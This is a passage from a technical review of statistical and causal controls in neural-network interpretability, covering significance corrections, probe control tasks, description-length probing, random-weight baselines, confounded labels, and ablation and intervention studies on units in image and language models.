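The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests. Here it requires p < 0.05 / 194,560, or about 0.00000026, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted pairs. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 · k/m, and accepts the first k pairs.

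Suppose 2,000 of the pairs have real relations, all strong enough to pass either correction. The table compares the cut-offs, with scores calculated for independent inputs.

| | No correction | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for p | 0.05 | 0.00054 | 0.00000026 |
| Expected false positives | 9,628 | 104 | 0.05 |
| Correlation needed with 6,150 inputs | 0.025 | 0.044 | 0.066 |
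| Correlation needed with 200 inputs | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Mutual information needed with 200 inputs and 8 bins | 0.05 bits | 0.09 bits | 0.16 bits |

A correction reduces the share of accepted pairs that are false from 83% to nearly zero, but a significant relation may still be very weak. For example, a correlation of 0.066 explains only 0.4% of a unit's variance.

Sellam and colleagues warn that searches like theirs are prone to this problem and that most such analyses either skip verification or use various methods for it. They test the selected units on new inputs, comparing baseline and treatment changes to the input, instead of correcting the p-values.

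### Shuffled labels and dependent inputs

A permutation test needs no formula for the distribution of chance scores. The analyst shuffles the labels, recomputes the score, and repeats this B times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (B + 1)

This works for any measure, including mutual information, because the upward bias of binned estimates affects real and shuffled labels alike. But p cannot be lower than 1/(B + 1), so reaching the Bonferroni cut-off above would take nearly four million shuffles. A method that needs fewer shuffles is to record only the highest score among all pairs in each one. A real score that exceeds 95% of these maxima is significant after correction for all the pairs, and a thousand shuffles are enough to estimate this threshold. If many units are near-duplicates, the threshold is also lower than Bonferroni's,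 because the search involves fewer distinct tests.

Significance formulas and ordinary shuffling both assume that inputs are independent, but tokens from one document share a topic, an author and a language. Suppose a dataset has 100 documents of 60 tokens each, the label is "French", and 20% of a unit's variance comes from differences between documents. Since all tokens in a document have the same label, the variance of a chance correlation is 1 + 59 × 0.2 = 12.8 times what it would be for 6,000 independent tokens. An unrelated unit then has p < 0.05 about 58% of the time, and a Bonferroni correction doesn't fix this because the individual p-values are wrong.

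The DeepBase speed tests had another source of dependence because their records overlapped. A new 30-character record started every five characters, so most characters appeared in six records. If a character's activations were the same each time, the true margin of error would be about 2.4 times the calculated one, even ignoring the dependence between neighbouring characters.

The remedy is to shuffle whole documents. For a label that applies to a whole document, such as "French", the analyst reassigns labels between documents. For a label that varies within a document, the analyst can pair one document's activations with another's label sequence, after cutting both to the same length. Splitting data for probes requires the same care. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), for example, keeps all trials based on one passage in the same cross-validation fold.

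### Random tags for words

A probe can succeed by memorizing words, even when it is trained and tested on separate documents. Most words are usually used as one part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word "table" from the network's activations can learn to label it a noun, whether or not the network represents nouns as a class.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much probes can memorize. They gave each word a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the 45 real part-of-speech tags, and used that tag for every occurrence of the word, whatever its context. For example, "the" might always be tagged as a plural noun. A probe can learn this control task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the control task.

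Each word must keep the same random tag wherever it occurs. If every occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could do better than chance on new text. When the tags are fixed, a probe that has memorized them also does well on the test sentences, and its accuracy is limited only by words that never occurred in training.

Hewitt and Liang used ELMo, a recurrent language model that gives each word a vector of 1,024 activations that depends on the sentence. They trained linear probes and multilayer probes, which have their own hidden layers, on about 40,000 sentences. The table shows results, in percent, for ELMo's first recurrent layer.

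| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, limited to 10 weighted sums | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

All six probes are about equally accurate on real tags, but the large multilayer probes can learn random tags almost as well. The linear probe has about 46,000 weights, compared with more than a million for the probe with one large hidden layer. Even the linear probe gets 71% of the random tags right, so linearity alone does not prevent memorization. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training sentences and a suitable L2 penalty all raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular safeguard,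 switches off random activations during training. It did not raise selectivity, and with 40% dropout the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer fell slightly, to 4.1.

A harder task was to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. For each word, the random rule chose one of three targets (the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last) and used it for every occurrence of that word. A probe with one hidden layer found 92.3% of the real links and 93.0% of the random ones. A simpler bilinear probe, which multiplies pairs of activations from the two words, found 89.0% of the real links and 82.4% of the random ones. Hewitt and Liang accept that a multilayer probe may still be the right choice for this task, because some information about grammatical links may be nonlinear.

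Researchers still assign random tags to words as a control, as in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). Other random-label controls test something different. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict a reasoning model's final answer to multiple-choice questions from its activations. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, was 88% accurate on the real answers and 28% accurate on random labels. If each question had its own random label, accuracy on the random labels had to be close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A control of that kind can expose leaks between training and test data, but it cannot measure how well a probe memorizes labels for inputs that recur.

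k-sparse probes have little room to memorize because they have so few weights, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. But choosing one neuron from thousands is itself a search through many pairs, so the analyst must still test the chosen neuron on new data.

### Objections to probe selectivity

Pimentel and colleagues, who prefer the most accurate probe whatever its size, have several objections to control tasks. The first is that the tasks remove the ambiguity of real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task. The best possible probe for such a task has no learned weights. It looks up each word's tag in the training data and guesses the most common tag for new words.

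Pimentel and colleagues also ask why analysts should penalize memorization, since learning words is part of knowing a language. Hewitt and Liang had noticed that their multilayer probe often labelled singular proper nouns ending in "s" as plural, such as "Systems" in a company name. They suspected that the probe was combining clues in a way the model did not. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the multilayer probe was still more accurate overall, so a simpler probe would be more misleading about the information in the activations. The two sides want to measure different things. Memorized tags are legitimate evidence of how much information the activations contain, but not of whether the network groups words into parts of speech.

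Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions as an alternative, which remove information from the activations instead of changing the labels. Their comparison of BERT with fastText, described earlier, used one that removes a word's context. The result depends heavily on the baseline. BERT did not consistently beat fastText, but it beat word vectors learned from the probe's own training data in all eleven languages, by 0.22 to 0.99 bits.

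*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task depends only on the probe. In its experiments, this accuracy dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a random model instead of a trained one. Hewitt and Liang also found that it varied with the network, but their accuracy was higher for the untrained one. Their linear probe's accuracy on random tags was about 76% for an untrained network that kept ELMo's trained word vectors, 71% for ELMo's first layer and 65% for its second. So a difference in selectivity between layers may only mean that words are easier to identify in one of them.

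### Counting the cost of learning

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid choosing between large and small probes by measuring how much effort it takes to achieve a probe's accuracy. Suppose two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, because a label to which it gives probability q takes only −log2 q bits to send. But the receiver also needs the probe, so the bits used to describe it count toward the total.

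One way to count this cost is the online code, which works as follows:

1. Send the first small block of labels without a probe, at log2 K bits each for K possible labels.
2. Both people train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Use that probe to encode the next block.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with larger blocks until all the labels have been sent.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 inputs with a binary label, and encoding the first 100 labels takes 100 bits. If the probe learns the concept from these, the other 900 might need 0.1 bits each, for a total of 190 bits. If it has to memorize many separate cases, the next 400 might need 0.9 bits each and the last 500 might need 0.1 bits each, for a total of 510 bits, even though both probes could end up equally accurate.

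The other method, the variational code, directly includes the bits the sender needs to specify the probe's weights, and more precise weights need more bits. Voita and Titov applied both methods to Hewitt and Liang's data, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives the results for the online code.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
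|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First recurrent layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second recurrent layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On the word vectors, which ignore context, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, so its selectivity was negative. But the code for random tags was much longer. Across ten probe sizes, accuracy on this layer was misleadingly higher for random tags in eight cases, whereas the code was shorter for real tags in all ten. Code length also ranked the two recurrent layers consistently, while their ranking by accuracy changed with the probe's random starting weights.

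Code length and selectivity can still disagree. The code for real tags is shorter for the first recurrent layer than for the second, but Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was more selective on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Code length measures how easily a probe learns the real tags, including any help from memorized words, while selectivity subtracts how easily the probe memorizes. Code length therefore suits questions about how accessible a concept is, and selectivity helps show whether word identity could explain a probe's success.

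The two codes agreed closely in these experiments, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that earlier work on other data found that variational codes were often much longer than online ones. The online code is easier to use because it only requires retraining an ordinary probe, but its length still depends on the type of probe and how the analyst trains it.

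### Networks with random weights

To test whether a network learned the information or merely passed it on from the input, analysts compare it with an untrained network of the same design. Neither random tags nor code length can show this. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018), Zhang and Bowman found that when probes had all the available labelled data, the best trained models beat untrained ones by only a few percentage points. The gap grew when the probes had less data, which fits Voita and Titov's idea that the amount of data needed is informative.

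Results on untrained models also depend on the measure. Sellam and colleagues' untrained translation model had no highly correlated units, but a probe could still detect periods, probably because random weights mix the input into every unit. A weighted sum of 1,000 units can undo enough of this mixing to detect one symbol. Higher-level labels such as "verb" are harder to detect because they cover thousands of words with unrelated random vectors.

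In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, a linear probe read parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from a version of ELMo with randomized recurrent layers. This network kept ELMo's trained word vectors, which already contain much of the information. A probe on the trained ELMo's second layer was only 0.3 points more accurate than this baseline, but its selectivity was 10.8 points higher. An analyst therefore has to say which weights are random, because keeping the word vectors tests what the later layers add, while randomizing everything tests the effect of training as a whole.

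*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a significance test, using the formula for a permutation test with random networks in place of shuffled labels. Probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted whether film reviews were positive better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialized networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The other layers may still have learned something, because a test on 500 or 1,000 sentences can miss real differences. The smallest possible p-value with 100 random networks is also about 0.01, which is too large to pass a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers. Passing would require at least 239 random networks.

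Voita and Titov compared trained ELMo with a version that kept only its word vectors. For parts of speech on the first recurrent layer, accuracy differed little (97.8% with training, 95.7% without), but the online code was about a third shorter with training (192 kilobits against 294). The trained model had the shorter code in nearly every comparison. One exception was the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where the variational code on the second layer was slightly longer with training (56.8 kilobits against 54.3).

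Recent studies use random networks as controls for both single units and probes. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched the raw dimensions of three language models for 175 features, counting a feature as found if its score was at least 0.75 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. With random weights, the search found none in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B and 11 in Mistral 7B. But the random models' average scores were 0.60 to 0.68, so a score of 0.65, though well above guessing, would be weak evidence of learning. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses a more demanding baseline for probes. It trains the random network's word vectors on the task and leaves only the later layers random, so the baseline can already encode each word's usual role.

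### Confounded labels

All these controls can fail if the labels coincide with another property in the data. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe meant to detect politicians that instead detects people's names or political content.

Suppose 500 inputs are names of politicians and 500 are not. One unit outputs 1 on every person's name and 0 otherwise, and another outputs 1 on all political content and 0 otherwise. Neither unit distinguishes politicians from everything else. The table shows how the units' scores on each measure depend on which inputs make up the 500 that are not politicians' names.

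| Inputs without the concept | Unit | Correlation | Mutual information | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, including 10 names and 10 political words | Either | 0.98 | 0.93 bits | 99% |
| Names of people outside politics | Person | Undefined | 0 bits | 50% |
| Names of people outside politics | Political content | 1 | 1 bit | 100% |
| 250 such names and 250 political phrases without names | Either | 0.58 | 0.31 bits | 75% |

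All three measures give the same wrong result in the first data set and improve in the last. No formula can do much better, because the labels for "politician" and "person" differ on only ten of the first 1,000 inputs. Even a method that adjusts for "person" would have to rely on those ten. If there were none, the two labels would be identical and every measure would give them the same score.

The earlier controls do not help either. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with people's names as well as with politicians, so the person unit easily passes a permutation test. A trained network may also represent people far better than an untrained one, so it can pass a comparison with an untrained network without representing politicians. Better inputs show that neither unit alone identifies politicians, but a probe that combines the units may still pass. In the last data set, only politicians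 activate both units, so a probe that adds the two activations and uses a cut-off of 1.5 is 100% accurate.

*Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) illustrates how statistical significance can mislead when data are confounded. The paper compares GPT-2's activations on passages from Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with those on an imitation by GPT-4. Of 32,768 neurons, 27,122 differed at p < 0.05. Chance would produce about 1,640 if the passages were independent, but they overlapped and came from only two texts. Even if nearly all the differences are real, the neurons may respond to Melville's vocabulary, the length of his words or features typical of GPT-4's writing rather than to literary quality. The paper also gives two values for the largest effect, 1.4 and 3.12 standard deviations, so its numbers may be unreliable. A better test would compare many authors with many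 imitations on the same subjects.

Some newer studies check for confounds by training a classifier on the text alone. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) does this for one of its probes, using word counts that give more weight to rare words, and requires the probe on the activations to beat this classifier by at least 10 percentage points. *Excess Separability* (2026) looks for signs that a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. It requires two controls, one with random labels and one with the strongest classifier the analyst can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

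A classifier trained on word counts can reveal only the confounds it can detect. Word counts don't show that an unfamiliar name is a person's, but a language model's activations may encode this from context. A probe for politicians could therefore be much more accurate than the word-count classifier and still detect only whether a name is a person's, unless the data include enough people who are not politicians.

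## Whether the model uses the units that score highly

A unit can pass every control for chance, memorization and confounded data and still have no effect on the model's output. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the unit.

Morcos and colleagues tested this in three kinds of image classifier: a network with two hidden layers for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They ablated units and measured how much the loss on test images rose. In the convolutional networks, each unit was a whole channel, so ablating it set the channel's activations to zero at every position in the image.

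They compared this damage with each unit's class selectivity. If the networks relied mainly on selective units, selectivity and damage would have a strong positive correlation. The rank correlation was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks. In the ImageNet network, ablating selective units did no more damage than ablating unselective ones.

Mutual information was also a poor predictor of damage overall. The results were slightly less consistent than for class selectivity, with some relation between mutual information and damage in the earliest and latest layers of the CIFAR-10 networks.

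Depth explains part of the negative correlation. In the convolutional networks, selectivity rose from early to late layers, while ablation did more damage in early layers. If early units had a selectivity of about 0.2 and late units about 0.6, and ablating an early unit did five times as much damage, the pooled correlation would be negative even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within each layer. Depth cannot explain the whole correlation, because when Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, they found a negative relation in the early layers and none in the later ones. No layer of the CIFAR-10 networks showed the strong positive relation one might expect.

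*Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) shows the same problem for mutual information. It ranks the neurons of two hidden layers in one list and ablates them in order, starting with those that have the least information about the class. In a network trained with dropout, most first-layer neurons had less information than any second-layer neuron, so the procedure removed most of the first layer before it reached the second. Accuracy fell because the second layer builds class-specific features from the general ones in the first. The paper concludes that this kind of ablation test cannot show whether a score predicts importance if the test ranks neurons from several layers together.

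Another reason for the weak relation is that class selectivity, like correlation and mutual information, does not measure the size of a unit's response. A unit that outputs 0.01 for cats and 0 for everything else has the maximum selectivity of 1, but ablating it hardly changes the input to the next layer unless its outgoing weights are very large.

### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a selective unit's effect. They ablated units in two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, and recorded accuracy separately for each class.

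One unit in an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Such losses barely change overall accuracy because it is an average over 365 classes, so a 23-point drop in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points.

Ablating any single unit in the three plotted layers lowered overall accuracy by less than 1%. But for more than half of the units in the fifth layer, ablation lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and the largest drop was 50 points. Removing the five units whose ablation most reduced a class's accuracy lowered that accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random units had almost no effect.

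Zhou and colleagues then compared several scores with the largest accuracy loss in any class. Removing more selective units caused larger losses by this measure, even though it reduced overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found. Intersection over union with labelled visual concepts also predicted the largest loss, but less strongly. The correlation between a unit's activation and the network's own probability for a class predicted it about as well as selectivity did. Because this correlation used the network's output, it is weaker evidence for correlation with human labels.

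The largest of 365 losses will usually be above zero by chance. As a control, Zhou and colleagues ablated random directions, each a weighted sum of many units, and found smaller losses than when they ablated single units.

The scores also helped to predict which class would be damaged most. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on units from three copies of the network and tested it on units from two others. It correctly predicted the most damaged class for 38.1% of units using selectivity, 38.3% using correlation and 38.7% using intersection over union, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes.

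The two studies are compatible, because selectivity predicts which classes an ablation will damage much better than it predicts the total damage. An analyst using any affinity score should therefore test a unit on inputs that contain its supposed concept as well as on the whole data set.

### Training for or against selectivity

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit that was present throughout training. It cannot show whether networks need to develop selective units in the first place. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, added a term to the training loss:

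total loss = classification loss − α · (average class selectivity of the hidden units)

A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The table shows what happened to test accuracy when they penalized it.

| Network and data | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | none detected |
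| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20-fold | about −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | −0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | about −1 point |

Rewarding selectivity did much more harm. ResNet18's accuracy dropped significantly even with the smallest reward tested, and fell to about 25% with the largest.

A network could satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to weighted sums of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the weighted sums with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty increased, so the penalty did more than move selectivity elsewhere. The exceptions were the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum hardly changed. There, a linear probe might still detect the classes easily after the scores of single units had dropped.

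The experiment shows that image classifiers can work well without highly selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. The network that Zhou and colleagues studied lost accuracy on bedrooms when they removed its bed unit, although it might have learned to recognize bedrooms without one if training had penalized selectivity. The experiment that penalized selectivity also covers only selectivity for output classes, not for other concepts such as curves or textures.

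In a second paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos describe a stricter test. If a network depends on single units that respond to curves, ablating them should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective each unit is for curves. If it depends more on groups of units, ablating a weighted sum of units that represents curves should lower accuracy more than ablating any single unit.

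The same paper describes mixed results for language models. Dalvi and colleagues found that ablating units selective for linguistic features did more harm than ablating less selective ones. But Donnelly and Roegiest ablated a well-known "sentiment neuron" and found that the network could still detect sentiment almost as well.

### Three rankings under two tests

Antverg and Belinkov tested whether the ranking that works best for probes also finds the neurons that a model uses. They studied two multilingual language models, M-BERT and XLM-R, which both represent each word by 768 activations per layer. The concepts were 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense, number and gender, in nine languages. They tested layers 2, 7 and 12 of each model. Not every language has every attribute, so there were 156 configurations in total.

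They compared three ways to rank neurons:

- by the average absolute weight in a linear probe
- by the Gaussian greedy search
- by mean difference

For an attribute with more than two values, they added up the absolute differences between the averages for every pair of values. They call this ranking "Probeless" because it requires no trained classifier.

In every configuration, the three lists of top 100 neurons had more neurons in common than the 1.7 expected by chance. The largest overlap was usually between probe weights and mean difference, as in the later comparison by Fan and colleagues. The mean difference was also the most consistent across languages. For example, 70 of its top 100 neurons for number were the same in Spanish and French, compared with 13 expected by chance.

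Antverg and Belinkov first compared the rankings by probe accuracy. They gave the top k neurons from each ranking to both a linear and a Gaussian probe, to separate the quality of the ranking from the quality of the probe. They did the same with each ranking reversed and with a random order, which made 14 combinations of ranking and probe.

In almost half of the configurations, every ranking did better than the random order and the random order did better than every reversed ranking, as expected. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. The Gaussian probe sometimes did better than the linear probe even with badly chosen neurons. In other configurations it did poorly, occasionally worse than always guessing the most common value, and the linear probe did better.

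With the linear probe, the Gaussian ranking did best for small sets of neurons, and the ranking by probe weights did best for large ones. The mean difference usually came third. The Gaussian probe was often more accurate than the linear probe, but it had lower probe selectivity once it had enough neurons, so memorized words probably explain part of its accuracy.

The second test was intervention, which needs no probe. Antverg and Belinkov changed the top neurons for an attribute and let the rest of the model predict the word. They counted a success when the prediction changed the attribute but kept the same dictionary form. For tense, changing "makes" to "made" counted, but changing it to "make" or "prepared" did not. They ran this test in English, Spanish and French, for which they had software to analyse the predicted words.

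In most configurations, ablating about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, by setting them to zero did not change the error rate. When errors did appear, the model mostly predicted punctuation or common words such as "and". Results did not differ clearly between the three rankings, and in some configurations a reversed ranking did better than the original.

They then tried shifting the neurons instead. To change a word from value z to value z′, they replaced the activation a_j of each chosen neuron with

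a_j + α_j · (average of neuron j for z′ − average of neuron j for z)

The multiplier α_j was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and decreased with rank. For Spanish gender in layer 2 of M-BERT, shifting the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences changed only the gender in 37% of predictions. Another 12% were wrong in other ways. Ablating the same neurons changed only the gender in 0% of predictions and made 1% wrong.

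The table gives the average success rate over eight combinations of language and attribute in three layers, along with the average number of neurons shifted. Each result comes from the point at which shifting more neurons stopped helping. The last row covers three single-language models.

| Model | Probe weights | Gaussian search | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-BERT | 21% (93 neurons) | 16% (91 neurons) | 25% (59 neurons) |
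| XLM-R | 20% (79 neurons) | 9% (90 neurons) | 20% (51 neurons) |
| Single-language models | 36% (51 neurons) | 32% (52 neurons) | 36% (33 neurons) |

On M-BERT, the mean difference had the highest success rate in 19 of the 24 cases, although it had usually come last in the probe test. The Gaussian ranking, which was the best for small probes, never came first. On XLM-R, the mean difference came first in 11 cases and probe weights in 8, with 5 ties, and their average success rates were equal. In the single-language models, the mean difference came first in 13 of 24 cases, but probe weights did so much better on French tense that the two averages were about the same.

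Antverg and Belinkov conclude that ranking neurons by mean difference tends to select ones that the model uses. However, their intervention favours this ranking. It shifts each neuron in proportion to its mean difference, so for an attribute with two values, the top neurons in this ranking receive the largest total shift possible for that number of neurons. The larger shifts may explain some of the extra successes, and are consistent with the finding that this ranking also caused more unintended errors. A fairer comparison would give each ranking the same total shift.

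The conclusion about the Gaussian ranking is more secure, at least compared with the ranking by probe weights. Neither ranking uses the mean difference directly, yet the one that was better for small probes was worse for changing the model's output.

### Mutual information against ablation

In October 2026, Kadir and colleagues compared mutual information and ablation as ways to rank single dimensions of attention heads in five language models. Each prompt contained a website's domain name and IP address, and the model had to copy one of them.

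They first narrowed the search to between one and nine heads per model whose removal hurt copying more than it hurt answers to control questions. They then ranked the dimensions of these heads by two scores. The ablation score was the average drop in the log-probability of the correct answer's first token when they set a dimension to zero. The mutual information score measured how well a dimension's activation distinguished copying prompts from arithmetic questions.

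They also trained a logistic-regression detector on the dimension with the highest ablation score. The table gives its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive prompt above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The last column is for records from a different source, mixed with trivia questions.

| Model | Heads kept | Top dimension in the two rankings | AUC, original source | AUC, new source |
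|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 | Same dimension | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | Same head, different dimension | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5 | Same head, different dimension | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 | Same head, different dimension | 0.969 | 0.463 |

The two rankings put the same dimension first in only one model. Agreement on the head is weak evidence, since there was only one head to choose from in Qwen3-8B and two in Gemma-4-E2B. But comparing only the top dimensions may exaggerate the disagreement, because two nearly equal dimensions can easily swap places. A correlation between the full rankings would be more informative.

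We should also expect some disagreement between the scores because they measure different things. The arithmetic prompts contained no record, so a dimension that is active whenever the prompt contains a record has high mutual information, even if the model doesn't need it to find the answer. Kadir and colleagues suggest that several dimensions may carry overlapping versions of the same signal.

A unit can also matter to the output without tracking the concept well. In Qwen3-8B, the dimension whose removal did the most damage was hardly better at detecting the concept than random dimensions of the same head, which had an average AUC of 0.633. A detector using all the head's dimensions reached an AUC of 1.000.

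The single-dimension detectors did poorly on the new data, and three of the five fell below chance, whereas detectors that used whole heads had an AUC of at least 0.971. In Qwen3.5-4B, both rankings selected the same dimension and its detector had been perfect, yet that detector's AUC dropped to 0.535. Agreement between a statistical score and an intervention therefore does not guarantee that a unit follows the concept in other data.

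### Changing a probe's answer and changing the model's

Harada and Hamada reported in April 2026 that the same neurons can have a strong effect on a probe and a much weaker effect on the model's own answers. They used average precision to find neurons in Llama 3 8B that respond to statements about one of five personality traits. The model's task was to name the trait a statement described.

To push the model from one trait to another, they set neurons for the target trait to their 99th percentile and neurons for the original trait to their 1st percentile. They did this for the top 30% of neurons for each trait, either in one layer or in the whole model. Given the model's size, that is about 4,300 neurons per trait in one layer or 138,000 in the whole model.

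In layer 16, Harada and Hamada's intervention changed a linear probe's answer to the target trait in more than 80% of cases for some traits, and few answers changed to a third trait. Changing the model's own answer was harder. When they changed neurons only in layer 16, the model almost never gave the target answer. When they changed neurons from every layer, the success rate reached about 50% at best and varied widely between traits. Attempts to produce "Agreeableness" or "Negative Emotionality" often produced "Extraversion" instead.

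The effect on the probe is weak evidence that the model uses these neurons. Harada and Hamada chose neurons that separated the traits on 60 statements, and trained the probe to separate the traits on the same statements. The probe reads the layer's activations, which include the output of the altered neurons, so a large effect is unsurprising. The model's answer is a better test because the later layers were not trained on those labels. They may not use the altered neurons' output, or they may get the same information from other parts of the model.

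### Redundant units

One weakness of ablation is that redundancy can hide a unit's importance. Suppose two units each output 1 when a concept is present, and a later unit activates if their sum exceeds 0.5. Ablating either one leaves a sum of 1, so the later unit still activates. Each seems unimportant when ablated alone, even though ablating both would stop the later unit from activating.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found a real example in Llama 3.1 8B. They started by scoring each neuron's influence on a prediction as

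|activation × rate at which the log-probability of the predicted token changes with the activation|

This score estimates how much ablating the neuron would change the log-probability. Unlike correlation, mutual information or a probe, it uses the model's output and needs no concept labels. Shilov and colleagues computed it for ten million prompts, grouped neurons that often scored highly together, and tested the groups by ablation.

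After "an", one group of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that begin with a vowel. To see how the six work together, Shilov and colleagues removed nearly all the other feed-forward neurons (which process each token separately) in those layers, then removed members of the group in every combination. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered predictions, averaged over 100 prompts.

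| Members of the group kept | Change in predictions |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest one alone | 0.68 |
| All except the strongest and one particular partner | 0.65 |
| None | 4.56 |

Even the strongest of the six neurons, which can produce most of the group's effect alone, seems unimportant if it is the only one removed, so ablating single units would suggest that the model uses none of them. But redundancy varies between groups. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

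Redundancy may also explain part of the original result on selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos point out that the 2018 study of cumulative ablation matched the result of Morcos and colleagues for single units, but found a mild benefit of selectivity when many units were ablated. Removing groups is therefore a better test, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of units. Six neurons have 64 subsets, so researchers can test every combination only for very small sets of neurons.

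### Activations outside the normal range

Ablation can also make an unimportant unit seem important. Suppose a unit's activation stays close to 5 whatever the input, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and carries almost no information about any concept. Setting the activation to zero moves it ten standard deviations from its average, and the next layer may fail because it has never received such an input.

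Replacing the activation with its average avoids this problem but can create another. Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 networks and found that replacing activations with their averages did more damage than setting them to zero. A likely reason is that many units in these networks output 0 on most inputs. If a unit outputs 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 on the rest, setting it to zero changes its output on only that 5%. Setting it to its average of 0.05 changes its output on every input to a value it never normally has.

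Shifts can go much further outside the normal range. In Antverg and Belinkov's experiment, the top neuron moved by eight times its mean difference. If its average was 0 for masculine words and 1 for feminine ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, its value for a typical masculine word would move from 0 to 8, seven standard deviations above the feminine average. Harada and Hamada kept each neuron within its own range, but thousands of neurons would hardly ever reach their extremes at the same time.

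*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common interventions produce activations unlike those that occur naturally. The difference is harmless if it does not affect the rest of the network, but "pernicious" if it triggers a mechanism that the network does not normally use.

Setting a unit's value by hand can make it look as though the model uses a unit that it normally ignores. Suppose units P and Q both output 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and the model's answer normally depends only on Q. A third unit also pushes the answer towards the concept, but it activates only if P exceeds Q by more than 0.5, which never happens on real inputs. If a researcher sets P to 1 on an input without the concept, the third unit activates and the answer shifts towards the concept. The researcher would wrongly conclude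 that the model normally uses P. Correlation, mutual information and probe accuracy are the same for P and Q, so they cannot reveal the error. Ablation can in this case, because setting P to 0 when the concept is present leaves the answer unchanged.

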